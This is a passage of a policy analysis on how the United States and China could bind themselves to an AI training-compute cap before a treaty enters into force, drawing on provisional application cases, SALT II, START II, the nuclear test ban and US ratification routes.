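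Sending the letter does put a state at a disadvantage, because the other side then knows that the state is abandoning the deal. A rival that learns this in March 2028 can start its own training run the same week. If the state instead trains in secret and the rival finds out in June, the rival may be months behind. The interim obligation is therefore most useful as a rule that a state should leave openly. Its weakness is that a government can train the model first and send the letter later. The letter would not excuse any earlier breach, but the government would still have the model.

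It is less clear whether a speech would end a signatory's obligations under Article 18. They last until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party, and a leader who tells reporters that AI needs no brakes may not have done that. Trump's statements on AI limits changed often during 2026, so the two governments would do well to agree that only written notice counts.

### Applying a treaty before it enters into force

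States that want more than the interim obligation can agree to apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force, which is called provisional application. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. Provisional application is common in treaties between two parties, such as the trade agreement between the United Kingdom and the European Union, which applied provisionally from 1 January to 30 April 2021.

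The most detailed account of the rules is the International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021). The guide is not binding, but most of it describes existing law. The UN General Assembly (2021) took note of it and commended it to governments' attention. A state that applies a treaty provisionally has a legal obligation to carry it out in good faith, unless the parties agree otherwise, and is responsible under international law if it does not. The obligation can begin at signature, on a fixed date or when one state notifies another.

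The parties can also choose which provisions to apply provisionally. The 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines, one of the guide's examples, let a state apply the central ban once it ratified, before the treaty entered into force. According to the guide, a treaty's monitoring bodies can also start work during provisional application, which would suit an AI agreement that needs inspectors before its limit takes effect.

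A state can end provisional application almost as easily as it can disown a signature. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it need only notify the others that it will not become a party. The International Law Commission considered adding the notice period that applies to some treaties already in force but decided against it, partly to keep the arrangement flexible. The obligation can therefore sometimes end as soon as the notice arrives. The parties may agree on a longer notice period, and two AI powers would have good reason to. If one of them commits a material breach, the other may suspend its own performance and resume it once the violator has remedied the breach.

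Domestic law is the main source of problems with provisional application. A state that has agreed to apply a treaty provisionally cannot later use its own laws to excuse a failure to do so. It can claim that its consent was invalid only if the consent manifestly violated a domestic rule of fundamental importance on who may make such agreements. But the parties can agree in advance that each will apply the treaty only as far as its own law allows.

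#### Syria and the Chemical Weapons Convention

In September 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty would not bind Syria for thirty days, but Syria declared that it would apply it provisionally in the meantime. Inspectors arrived on 1 October, and Syrian personnel began destroying equipment under their supervision on 6 October, eight days before the treaty took effect for Syria.

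The legal basis was shaky. The Convention has no clause on provisional application, and its negotiators never discussed the idea. The head of the organization that runs it replied that he would forward Syria's "request" to the member states. Neither they nor the organization objected. But in its later guide, the International Law Commission took the view that other states must expressly accept such a declaration and that a lack of objection is not enough.

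This made little practical difference in 2013, because a UN Security Council resolution required Syria to cooperate anyway and the threat of force was recent. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. But it had not declared everything, and international investigators found it responsible for another sarin attack in 2017. The case shows that inspectors can start within weeks when a government is under enough pressure. Two AI powers that signed a cap would be unlikely to face such pressure.

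#### Russia and the Energy Charter Treaty

Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in the energy industry, in 1994 and never ratified it. Article 45 committed signatories to apply the treaty provisionally as far as this was consistent with their constitutions, laws and regulations. Signatories could opt out by declaration when they signed, but Russia did not. It gave notice only in 2009 that it would not become a party.

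By then Russia had broken up Yukos, once its largest private oil company, and three former majority shareholders had begun arbitration under the treaty. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay them $50 billion for expropriating the company. Russia had argued that its law did not allow arbitration of such a dispute, so Article 45 excluded the treaty's arbitration clause and Russia had never validly agreed to arbitrate. The tribunal rejected this argument and held that the whole treaty applied because Russian law allowed provisional application in general.

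A Dutch district court agreed with Russia in 2016 and set the awards aside. The Hague Court of Appeal restored them in 2020. It held that Article 45 excluded a provision from provisional application only if domestic law prohibited applying that kind of provision provisionally, and that Russian law had no such prohibition. In November 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court dismissed Russia's arguments about interpreting the treaty and sent back only a claim that the shareholders had committed fraud, according to the Russian state agency TASS. The court rejected Russia's last appeal on 17 October 2025 and called this "a definitive end" to the Dutch litigation, AP (2025) reported.

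The shareholders have yet to collect most of what Russia owes them. English courts held in 2023 and 2025 that state immunity did not protect Russia from the enforcement case, as the High Court's *Hulley v Russia* (2026) records. On 2 March 2026 the High Court ruled that the shareholders could enforce the awards in Britain. With interest, Russia now owes more than $65 billion. The shareholders have recovered about $1.9 million, largely by selling vodka trademarks, according to The Moscow Times' *British Court Allows Yukos Shareholders to Pursue Russian Assets in $65Bln Dispute* (2026).

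Russia has appealed. In October the Court of Appeal ordered it to put up nearly £1 million in security because of a "real risk" that it would not pay if it lost (Simson, 2026, *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*). A US federal court in Washington has paused the shareholders' suit (Dreid, 2026, *DC Judge Pauses Decade-Old $50B Yukos-Russia Award Suit*). The court had earlier asked why the suit should not wait for an appeal court to decide a parallel case that raises the same underlying issue (Law360, *Pause Mulled In $50B Yukos, Russia Award Case*).

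The courts have confirmed that a state can incur an enormous liability under a treaty it never ratified. But the shareholders had an arbitration clause and could try to seize Russian property in several countries. A state that complained about an AI training run would have neither advantage unless the treaty gave it a tribunal, and a ruling ten years later would not undo the model. Most of the argument was over one loosely worded exception for domestic law. Negotiators of an AI cap could avoid a similar dispute by listing, before they sign, the laws that prevent each state from applying it.

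### The rush before a limit applies

A developer with more chips can start a run later and still finish before the example cap takes effect. With the 100,000 chips described earlier, a 10^27 FLOP run takes about 289 days, so a developer would have to start by mid-September 2027. With 400,000 chips, the same run takes 72 days and could start as late as 19 April 2028.

Stockpiling chips has a longer effect, because the cap restricts how a developer uses its chips but not how many it owns. A state that went from 100,000 to 400,000 chips during the interim period would cut the time needed for a run the size of the cap from 29 days to about 7. After July 2028, that state could break the limit faster than an inspector could report it, even if it had obeyed every rule until then. Buying the chips would probably not breach Article 18 either, since the state could still comply.

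#### A standstill from the date of signature

In a standstill, both states promise not to exceed the existing level before the agreement takes effect. If the largest model in either country at signature had been trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, a standstill could allow further training runs up to that size and rule out 10^27. A common ceiling would let the trailing state catch up. If each state had to stop at its own level, the leader would keep its advantage and the trailing state would have less reason to sign. Trade negotiators used the same idea in 1986, when governments opening the Uruguay Round promised not to adopt trade measures to improve their negotiating positions.

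Only a few procedural provisions of a treaty, such as those on ratification and entry into force, apply automatically before the treaty is in force. A standstill clause in an unratified treaty therefore does not bind anyone just because its text mentions the date of signature. To be bound from signature, the two states would have to apply the clause provisionally or put it in a separate agreement that takes effect when they sign.

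An American president could probably sign a separate agreement without the Senate, at least for training that the federal government funds or directs. Stopping a private developer is harder. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but the order did not limit the size of those runs, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Without a new statute, the president would have to rely on promises from the few companies able to train at that scale, or on conditions in federal contracts. China would also need a new rule for training, unless it gave its developers private instructions, which would leave the United States little to inspect.

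#### A baseline date

A baseline date leaves states free to expand before a treaty takes effect, but they gain no advantage under the treaty by doing so. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, signed in September 1987, measured its first limits against 1986 levels, so a country could not raise its allowance by increasing production after the signing.

Suppose a treaty also limited chips, letting each state keep 80 per cent of its stock. A state with 600,000 chips at signature buys another 400,000 before July 2028. It could keep 800,000 if the treaty counted chips at entry into force, but only 480,000 if it counted them at signature, because the extra purchases would not raise its allowance. The treaty could apply the same method to models by requiring each state to lock away any model trained above the cap after 1 January 2027.

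A baseline discourages developers only if they believe the treaty will take effect. Suppose a large run costs 50 and produces a model worth 100 if it stays in use, but only 30 if the treaty takes it out of use in July 2028. The 30 comes from early use and what the developer's engineers learned. If the treaty has an even chance of entering into force, the model is worth 65 on average and the run goes ahead. If the chance is 90 per cent, the average falls to 37, which is less than the run costs.

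A baseline needs less domestic law at signature than the alternatives because it doesn't prohibit anything yet. Governments still need the power to collect reliable records of chips and training runs from the chosen date. Later they need a law to seal chips and models that exceed the baseline, and American companies might claim compensation for the sealed property. Announcing the date publicly at signature would weaken that claim, since companies that kept buying would have known the risk.

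#### Provisional application of the cap alone

The two states could also apply the 10^26 FLOP ceiling from the day they sign and leave inspections and other provisions until ratification. Of the three remedies, only this one makes the full cap binding in the interim, so a government that allowed a 10^27 FLOP run would be in breach. But until inspections began, each state would have to rely on its intelligence services to check the other's compliance.

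Provisional application also requires the most from domestic law. The International Law Commission stressed that it is not a means of bypassing domestic procedures. A president who promised to apply the cap at once would need power over private training runs on the day of signature. Without that power, the United States would either breach the agreement from the start or have to insist on an exception like the one in the Energy Charter Treaty, which could leave the promise with almost no effect. In 1994 the United States agreed to apply a treaty on deep seabed mining provisionally, but the arrangement ended in 1998 because the Senate had still not approved the treaty.

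| Remedy | Effect on a 10^27 FLOP run before July 2028 | Effect on buying chips | Domestic law needed at signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standstill at 4 × 10^26 FLOP | Forbids it | None, unless it covers chips | Power to stop private runs, or promises from developers |
| Baseline date | Allows it, but locks the model away later | Denies credit for late purchases | Power to collect records |
| Provisional application of the cap | Forbids it | None | Power to enforce the full cap |

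No single remedy deals with both training and chips. The two governments could write a baseline date into the treaty and sign a separate standstill for the runs they fund or direct themselves. Provisional application could then begin once each has notified the other that its domestic rules are in force. If it began in October 2027, the cap would apply nine months before the treaty takes effect, in time to prevent the run that a developer with 400,000 chips could otherwise start in April 2028.

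## How unratified nuclear arms treaties have held

Nuclear powers have several times kept to arms limits for years without a treaty in force requiring it. SALT II (1979) capped American and Soviet missiles and bombers, START II (1993) would have cut American and Russian warheads, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) prohibits every nuclear explosion. None has taken effect. Governments left SALT II pending for seven years, START II for nine and the test ban for thirty, all far longer than the eighteen months in the example cap.

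### SALT II

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. The treaty set a limit of 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers for each side, which would fall to 2,250 by the end of 1981, and lower limits for missiles that carried several warheads. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside, and the Senate never voted on it.

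In 1980 Carter announced that the United States would comply with SALT II as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Ronald Reagan called the treaty "fatally flawed" while campaigning against Carter, but in 1982 he promised not to undercut it if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

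This promise was easy to keep at first. When the two leaders signed, the United States had 550 launchers for land-based missiles with multiple warheads and planned no more, while the Soviet Union had about 600. SALT II allowed each side 820. In a May 1986 statement, Reagan cited these figures as proof that the treaty was bad (Reagan Library, 1986). They also help explain why he was willing to observe it for four years. Both governments kept to the ceilings that suited their plans, but the Soviet Union never made the one large cut in the treaty. It had 2,504 launchers and bombers at signing and would have had to give up about 250 of them if the treaty had taken effect.

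The policy did occasionally affect what the United States deployed. In 1985 a new Trident submarine would have put the country over one of the ceilings, so Reagan gave up an older missile submarine, the *Sam Rayburn*. The White House insisted that he had done this to give the Soviet Union more time to change its behaviour rather than to comply with an unratified treaty. That year a critic at the Heritage Foundation complained in *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* that the country was obeying the agreement as if it were law.

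By then the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing about Soviet compliance with SALT II. The treaty let each country introduce one new type of light intercontinental missile. The Soviet Union had already used its allowance on the SS-24 when it began deploying the SS-25, which it described as a modernized SS-13. The treaty permitted modernization if the missile's main dimensions and weights stayed within 5 per cent of the original's. American officials calculated that the SS-25 exceeded this margin. They also complained that the Soviet Union was encrypting the data its missiles transmitted during test flights, which made the calculation harder to check. Two AI powers could similarly argue over whether a developer had trained a new model or only updated an old one.

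On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would base its forces on the Soviet threat rather than on the SALT limits. The country would stay within those limits for some months because the navy was about to retire two more submarines. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the submarines' reactor cores were exhausted and that officials had long said refitting them would be a waste of money. In November the air force equipped its 131st B-52 bomber with cruise missiles, which put the country over the limit.

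Reagan later wrote, in *National Security Decision Directive 260*, that Soviet non-compliance was the primary reason for his decision. It was probably part of the reason, but he had been making the same complaints for years while keeping the policy. The change in 1986 was that he would have had to dismantle working weapons to stay under the ceiling once the bombers were ready. The treaty would also have expired by then, even if the Senate had approved it.

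The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022) says both states honoured the treaty's terms until 1986. This is fair for most of the numerical ceilings but overstates Soviet compliance on the SS-25 missile and on cuts. Senator Alan Cranston warned at the time that talk of abandoning the limits would invite a similar response from the Kremlin, but in December 1986 the Soviet government announced that it would stay within them for the time being. Neither side had been planning a build-up that the ceilings would have prevented.

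### START II

George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II on 3 January 1993. It would have reduced each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed long-range warheads and banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Putting several warheads on one such missile gives each side a reason to fire first, because one incoming warhead can destroy them all before launch.

START II's ban on land-based missiles with multiple warheads fell more heavily on Russia, which kept a larger share of its warheads on such missiles. To match American numbers without them, Russia would have had to build many new single-warhead missiles when it had little money (Boese 2002, *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*). The US Senate approved the treaty by 87 votes to 4 in January 1996. The treaty had too little support in the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, to come to a vote there.

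In 1997 the United States and Russia tried to rescue START II with a protocol that moved the deadline for the cuts from the start of 2003 to the end of 2007. They also signed agreements clarifying which missile defences the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed. Unrelated disputes then further delayed the Duma's vote on ratification. The Duma postponed a vote in December 1998 after American and British air strikes on Iraq, and another in April 1999 over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brief Chronology of START II*.

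The Duma finally approved START II in April 2000 by 288 votes to 131. By then, many Russian politicians who disliked the treaty saw it as a way to hold the United States to the ABM Treaty. The ratification law barred Russia from exchanging the ratification documents until the United States had ratified the 1997 protocol and the agreements on missile defence. Senate opponents of the ABM Treaty had already vowed to defeat those agreements (Carnegie Endowment, 2000), and the Clinton administration never submitted them. Both legislatures had approved START II, but each on terms that the other side would not meet.

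According to the research organization NTI, the Senate required the president to seek its approval for any cuts below the ceilings of START I, the treaty already in force, for as long as START II had not taken effect. A president who wanted to reassure Moscow by making START II's cuts early would have had to go back to the Senate first.

The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002. Russia declared the next day that it no longer had a legal duty to refrain from what START II prohibited. US officials seemed neither surprised nor much troubled, partly because Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin had signed a replacement treaty three weeks earlier that set a lower limit on warheads and did not ban multiple-warhead missiles.

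START II probably did little to restrain either government during those nine years. Neither the original deadline for the cuts nor the later one had arrived, so the treaty had not yet required either government to give up anything. Both continued to carry out START I, which included inspections, but they were bound to do so regardless of START II.

The lapsed ban on multiple-warhead land-based missiles did not legally bind either country. The United States still retired its largest such missile by 2005 and had reduced the rest to one warhead each by 2014, because it preferred to carry its warheads on submarines. Russia kept its old multiple-warhead missiles in service and began deploying a new one around 2010, because it found them the cheapest way to keep up.

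### The nuclear test ban

Negotiations on the test ban began in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in January 1994. Hall (2026) recalls in *30 years later* that France and China announced during the negotiations that they needed to conduct final tests. France, which had not tested since 1991, carried out six explosions in the Pacific between September 1995 and January 1996, partly to collect data for computer simulations of explosions. China conducted its last declared test on 29 July 1996. These tests before the ban were legal because neither state had signed the treaty yet. Both signed on 24 September 1996, the first day they could.

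India blocked consensus on the test ban treaty in Geneva, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote. The text kept an unusually demanding condition that the treaty enters into force only 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it. The 44, which include India, are the states that took part in the conference and had nuclear power or research reactors. By September 2026, 179 states had ratified the treaty, but ratifications from nine of the 44 were still missing. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023.

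The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999, with 48 votes in favor and 51 against; approval required 67. Opponents doubted that the United States could detect small tests by other countries or keep its own weapons reliable without testing. The country nevertheless continued the testing moratorium it had begun in 1992, whether or not the president supported the treaty. In 2018 the first Trump administration announced that it would not seek ratification, which arguably ended the US interim obligation not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

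#### Monitoring without a treaty in force

The signatories set up a preparatory commission in Vienna and began building the treaty's monitoring network before they had any legal right to the inspections it would support. The network is designed to have 337 stations and laboratories, which detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases in the atmosphere. Robert Floyd, the commission's head, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November 2026 that more than 90 per cent of the network was ready. It can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT anywhere in the world. That is about a thirtieth the size of the Hiroshima bomb and half the size of the smallest explosion its designers aimed to detect.

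North Korea's six underground nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 were the network's first real trials, and it detected all of them. The first test had a yield of less than 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the network was far from complete, but 22 seismic stations recorded it. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon consistent with a leak from the test site. North Korea had not signed the treaty, so it had not broken it. But when the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, the data left other governments in no doubt about what had happened.

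Russia revoked its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in November 2023, saying it wanted the same status as the United States. It also promised not to test as long as the United States did not. A month later it completed the last of its 32 monitoring stations, and it still sends their data to Vienna. A government can evidently find monitoring useful even after weakening its commitment to a test ban, perhaps because it learns about other countries' tests too.

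Inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty enters into force. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were rehearsing such a visit in Namibia, with planted evidence and a team playing the inspected state. The lack of inspections matters most for very small explosions, which are the subject of the present dispute.

#### The accusations since 2025

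On 30 October 2025 President Trump said he had directed the Department of War to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy is responsible for nuclear weapons tests and already conducts many that involve no nuclear explosion. Statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clarify whether Trump meant testing nuclear explosives or the missiles that carry them.

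His officials later gave alleged Chinese testing as the reason. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, accused China of a secret test on 22 June 2020 near its old test site at Lop Nur, according to *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026). He cited a seismic event of magnitude 2.75 recorded in Kazakhstan. He suspected that China had muffled the shock by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, a technique known as decoupling. China called the charge an outright lie. Floyd responded that his network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, though the alleged explosion may have been too small for it to detect. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no unusual activity at the site in satellite images.

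The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) calls the evidence inconclusive. An inspection in the summer of 2020 might have settled the question. Without one, the United States cannot prove its accusation and China cannot disprove it. The suspicion is enough for American officials to argue that U.S. restraint puts the country at an "intolerable disadvantage".

The United States had not announced an explosive nuclear test by late November 2026. A State Department official told senators in March that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, according to Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026). On 30 September, American scientists set off a large conventional explosive in a Nevada tunnel to imitate a decoupled nuclear blast and learn to recognize one (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026). Better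 detection would strengthen the test ban, whatever the government's motive.

Russia has promised a proportionate response to any nuclear test. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) reports that Mikhail Ulyanov, a senior Russian diplomat, thought it "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

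### Did the nuclear powers still need to test?

Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and about ten in the thirty years since. Sceptics of the treaty's influence argue that the main powers stopped because they had learned what they needed. The United States had conducted 1,030 tests and the Soviet Union 715. Both trusted their existing weapons and, after the Cold War, had little demand for new designs. American laboratories could check ageing warheads with computer models and with "subcritical" experiments, which use nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. France stopped once it had the data for its own simulations. North Korea, which had no earlier tests to learn from, tested six times.

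An earlier voluntary moratorium supports the sceptics. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban, but all three were still developing new weapons and badly wanted to test them. The halt lasted less than three years. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing with two days' warning, and it carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. It must have begun preparing well before the announcement. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the first Soviet explosion.

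The sceptics' argument fits China and India less well. China had carried out only 45 tests when it stopped, and it has since expanded and modernized its arsenal without another explosion, unless the American accusations are true. India has tested far less. A scientist who helped run its 1998 tests said in 2009 that its hydrogen bomb had not worked properly and that the country needed to test again. India has not tested since 1998, although it never signed the treaty. One likely reason is that it could lose its access to international trade in nuclear fuel and reactors, which it gained in 2008 on the understanding that it would keep its moratorium. American law also provides for nuclear cooperation with India to end if it tests.

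The United States did not need to test partly because of its own policy. American weapons scientists were reluctant to give up testing in the early 1990s, and the Clinton administration won the laboratories' support for a complete ban by promising them the computers, lasers and other facilities to do without tests. A government that had expected to resume testing in a few years would have had less reason to spend tens of billions of dollars on a substitute.

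A country also cannot judge its need for tests without considering what its rivals will do. Experts interviewed in Losey's *Experts* (2025) expected other countries to follow if the United States resumed testing, which would give them a chance to catch up in knowledge. The United States' large lead in test data is most valuable while no other country is adding to its own. If US officials come to believe that China is testing secretly, the same reasoning would favor resuming US tests.

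The sceptics are probably right about the United States and Russia in the 1990s, but their argument does not explain India and may not explain China. It also leaves out how much the fear of setting off a round of tests by other countries has helped sustain the moratorium since then.

### What restrained the governments

The table gives a rough judgement of how much each possible restraint mattered in the three cases.

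| Restraint | SALT II | START II | Test ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Weak | Weak | Some for signatories, none for the three states that never signed |
| Reputation | Some, mainly with allies and Congress | Weak | Strong, except for North Korea |
| Fear of a reciprocal response | Strong | Weak, since no cuts were due yet | Strong |
| Verification | Good for counting launchers, poor for missile design | Good, through START I | Good above about 500 tonnes |
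| Lack of interest in the forbidden act | Strong until 1986 | Strong for the United States, weak for Russia | Strong for the United States and Russia, less so for China and India |

Legal obligation did little to hold countries to SALT II or START II. Reagan regarded SALT II as a political commitment, and Russia ended whatever duty it had under START II with a single statement. For the test ban, the effect of law is difficult to separate from other influences. India and Pakistan have kept their moratoriums since 1998 without signing, about as faithfully as countries that did sign. But the treaty's 188 signatures have made any test look like a violation of a nearly universal rule, which makes the diplomatic consequences worse even for countries that haven't signed.

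Countries could verify compliance without a treaty in force, but they had to agree on what to look for. They could count silos and submarines by satellite but could not settle whether the SS-25 was a new missile, and seismic data cannot establish what happened near Lop Nur. In both disputes, the side that suspected a violation used the uncertainty to justify loosening its own restraint.

Governments also kept to ceilings much more readily than they made cuts. The Soviet Union stayed near its existing level under SALT II and did not make the reduction to 2,250. Russia never gave up its multiple-warhead missiles. This suggests that, under the example cap, the two states would be more likely to hold training at its existing level than to reduce it to the cap before the treaty required it.

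### How a limit on AI training differs

Only governments test nuclear weapons, and they earn nothing from it. Frontier models are commercial products, and their developers have investors who expect larger models and customers who pay for them. A president who wants to keep a moratorium on training therefore has to restrain companies as well as officials. The president controls the nuclear laboratories and Congress controls their funding, so no nuclear test takes place if both do nothing, whereas AI training continues without any government action.

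Resuming nuclear tests is also slow. The US government has estimated that it would need two to three years to prepare a fully instrumented underground test, and more than a year after Trump's directive there had been no explosion. During such a delay, opponents can organize and rivals can offer talks. AI developers need no such preparation to train new models, because they can use the same data centres that serve their customers.

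Observing a training run from outside is harder too. The shock from a nuclear explosion crosses borders, so other countries can record it without the tester's permission. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example would draw roughly 140 megawatts, and a data centre of that size is visible in satellite images. But observers cannot easily determine from the images whether it is training one large model, training ten small ones or answering users' questions. A run lasts for days or weeks, but that helps only an observer who can see inside the building. The dispute over Lop Nur concerns explosions too small to be detected by a global network that took almost thirty years to build. No comparable network exists for AI training, so even a run far above the cap might go unnoticed.

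The most important difference between a nuclear test ban and a cap on AI training is the value of what each forbids. After a thousand nuclear tests, another one taught American scientists relatively little, and simulation could replace much of it. Training runs above 10^26 FLOP become more attractive each year. The substitutes for them are also less reassuring, because more efficient training methods give developers stronger models under the cap, while subcritical experiments let a country maintain the weapons it already had.

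Thirty years of restraint on nuclear testing is weak evidence that two AI powers would observe a cap for the eighteen months before it takes effect. The 1958 moratorium is closer to the AI case, because the states observing it were still racing to develop the weapons they had agreed not to test.

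## Choosing a route to ratification and a condition for entry into force

START II and the nuclear test ban both stalled after signature, partly because their conditions for taking effect were hard to meet. The Senate and the Duma each approved START II on terms that the other side would not meet, and the test ban gave each of 44 states a veto over its entry into force. Negotiators of an AI limit can lower this risk through the kind of agreement they sign, which determines who has to approve it at home, and the condition they set for entry into force, which determines whose ratification it needs.

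### The American routes

In American usage, only an agreement that goes to the Senate for a two-thirds vote is a treaty. Presidents generally use this route for arms control (Brookings, 2020). Approval takes 67 votes if every senator is present, so in practice a treaty needs support from both parties. The Senate can also attach conditions, and the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them (Mulligan, *International Law and Agreements*, 2023).

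More than 90 per cent of US international agreements take forms other than a treaty. One is the congressional-executive agreement, which both houses of Congress approve by passing a statute. This formally requires only ordinary majorities, though most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. The United States joined the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) this way. According to ASIL's *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, the prevailing legal view is that a president can use this route wherever a treaty would do. Some scholars dispute this for arms control, and no court has settled the question.

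How quickly an agreement takes effect seems to depend more on the amount of opposition than on the route. Richard Nixon signed the ABM Treaty and the SALT I interim agreement on 26 May 1972. He sent the first to the Senate as a treaty and the second to both houses of Congress for approval by joint resolution, which is a form of statute. Both entered into force on 3 October. The free trade agreement that replaced NAFTA was also approved by statute, but it took effect 19 months after it was signed.

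Approving a cap on AI training by statute has a practical advantage over approving it by treaty. Congress would have to pass a law to stop private training runs even if the Senate had approved a treaty, so supporters of a treaty have to win two-thirds of the Senate and then a vote in both houses. If they use a statute, one bill can approve the agreement, give a regulator its powers and restrict the president's right to leave.

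A two-thirds vote in the US Senate is good evidence of support for a treaty at the time, but it does not bind a later president to stay in the treaty. The Constitution gives the Senate a part in making treaties but does not say who can end them, and presidents have ended them alone. Jimmy Carter did so with the defence treaty with Taiwan, and the Supreme Court declined to rule on whether he could. George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty the same way. In January 2026 Trump ordered US withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved.

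Congress can write exit terms into a statute. When it authorized membership of the World Health Organization in 1948, it provided for withdrawal on one year's notice. Trump gave notice in 2020, but Joe Biden cancelled it before the year was up. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and this time the withdrawal took effect because no new administration arrived in time to stop it. Mulligan reports that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2018 that a president may withdraw unilaterally from a congressional-executive agreement unless the authorizing statute restricts this. Congress has since gone further with NATO, passing a 2023 law that forbids the president to withdraw without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a new statute. No president has challenged the law yet, so it is uncertain whether it would hold.

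A president can also make a binding agreement, called a sole executive agreement, without any vote. It can cover only what the president has the constitutional authority to carry out, which excludes most private training runs. Some lawyers defend a looser standard, under which the president needs no specific authorization if existing law already allows the government to carry out the agreement and Congress has not objected. The Obama administration made a similar argument when it joined the Paris Agreement. A cap on private training would not meet this standard because it needs new law.

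A political commitment is the quickest route, but also the easiest to abandon. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was one, and Trump withdrew from it in 2018 without breaking any treaty. This route suits a temporary promise, such as a standstill on federally funded training runs, better than a lasting limit.

The table gives a rough judgement of how the routes compare for a cap on private training.

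| Route | Approval | Speed | Durability | How a later president could leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate, then a law on private developers | From a few months to never | Good while both parties support it | By giving notice, probably without Congress |
| Statute | Both houses, usually with 60 senators | From a few months to about two years | Good if the law restricts exit | By giving notice, unless the law forbids it |
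| President's own authority | None | Days | Poor, and it cannot reach most private runs | By giving notice |
| Political commitment | None | Days | Poor | By announcing it |

For the example cap, the statute is the better choice because a treaty without the law on private developers would bind the United States to enforce a cap it had no means of enforcing. Beijing would be right to worry more about that than about the difference between 60 and 67 Senate votes. The strongest argument for a treaty is that a foreign government would learn more from the larger vote, and a president who can get 67 votes should probably do so.

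### Would a training cap count as arms control?

A 1961 American law, 22 U.S.C. § 2573, limits how the president can enter into arms agreements. It prohibits action that would oblige the country to limit its "Armed Forces or armaments" in a "militarily significant manner" unless the president uses the treaty power or Congress passes further legislation. This is why Nixon took the SALT I interim agreement to Congress. If the law covers a cap on AI training, a president cannot commit the country to one by signature alone.

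The law does not define armaments. The same chapter of the U.S. Code defines arms control as the limitation of "armed forces and armaments of all kinds", which is broad but doesn't settle whether a language model is an armament. Another provision in the chapter, on what agencies must report to the Secretary of State, lists "technology with potential military application" separately from armaments, so Congress apparently considered the two different. A commercial model that writes software and answers customers' questions fits the technology category much better, so a cap on civilian developers alone probably falls outside section 2573.

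The example cap applies to any developer in either country, including military laboratories. If the best available models help to plan operations or find weaknesses in an enemy's networks, denying the armed forces any model trained above 10^26 FLOP seems to limit those forces significantly, and so to fall under the law. Negotiators could exempt military models to keep the agreement outside the law, but the exemption would ruin the agreement, since each side most fears what the other's military might build.

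A president determined to act alone would have other arguments. Section 2573 restricts action under "this chapter or any other Act", so the president could claim that it does not cover agreements based purely on constitutional powers. That claim has been slightly easier to make since 1994, when Congress rewrote the provision and replaced "any other law" with "any other Act", though the change may have been only tidying up. The 1994 version also added the words about military significance, so a minor limit no longer needs approval. Political commitments fall outside the section because they do not legally oblige the country to do anything.

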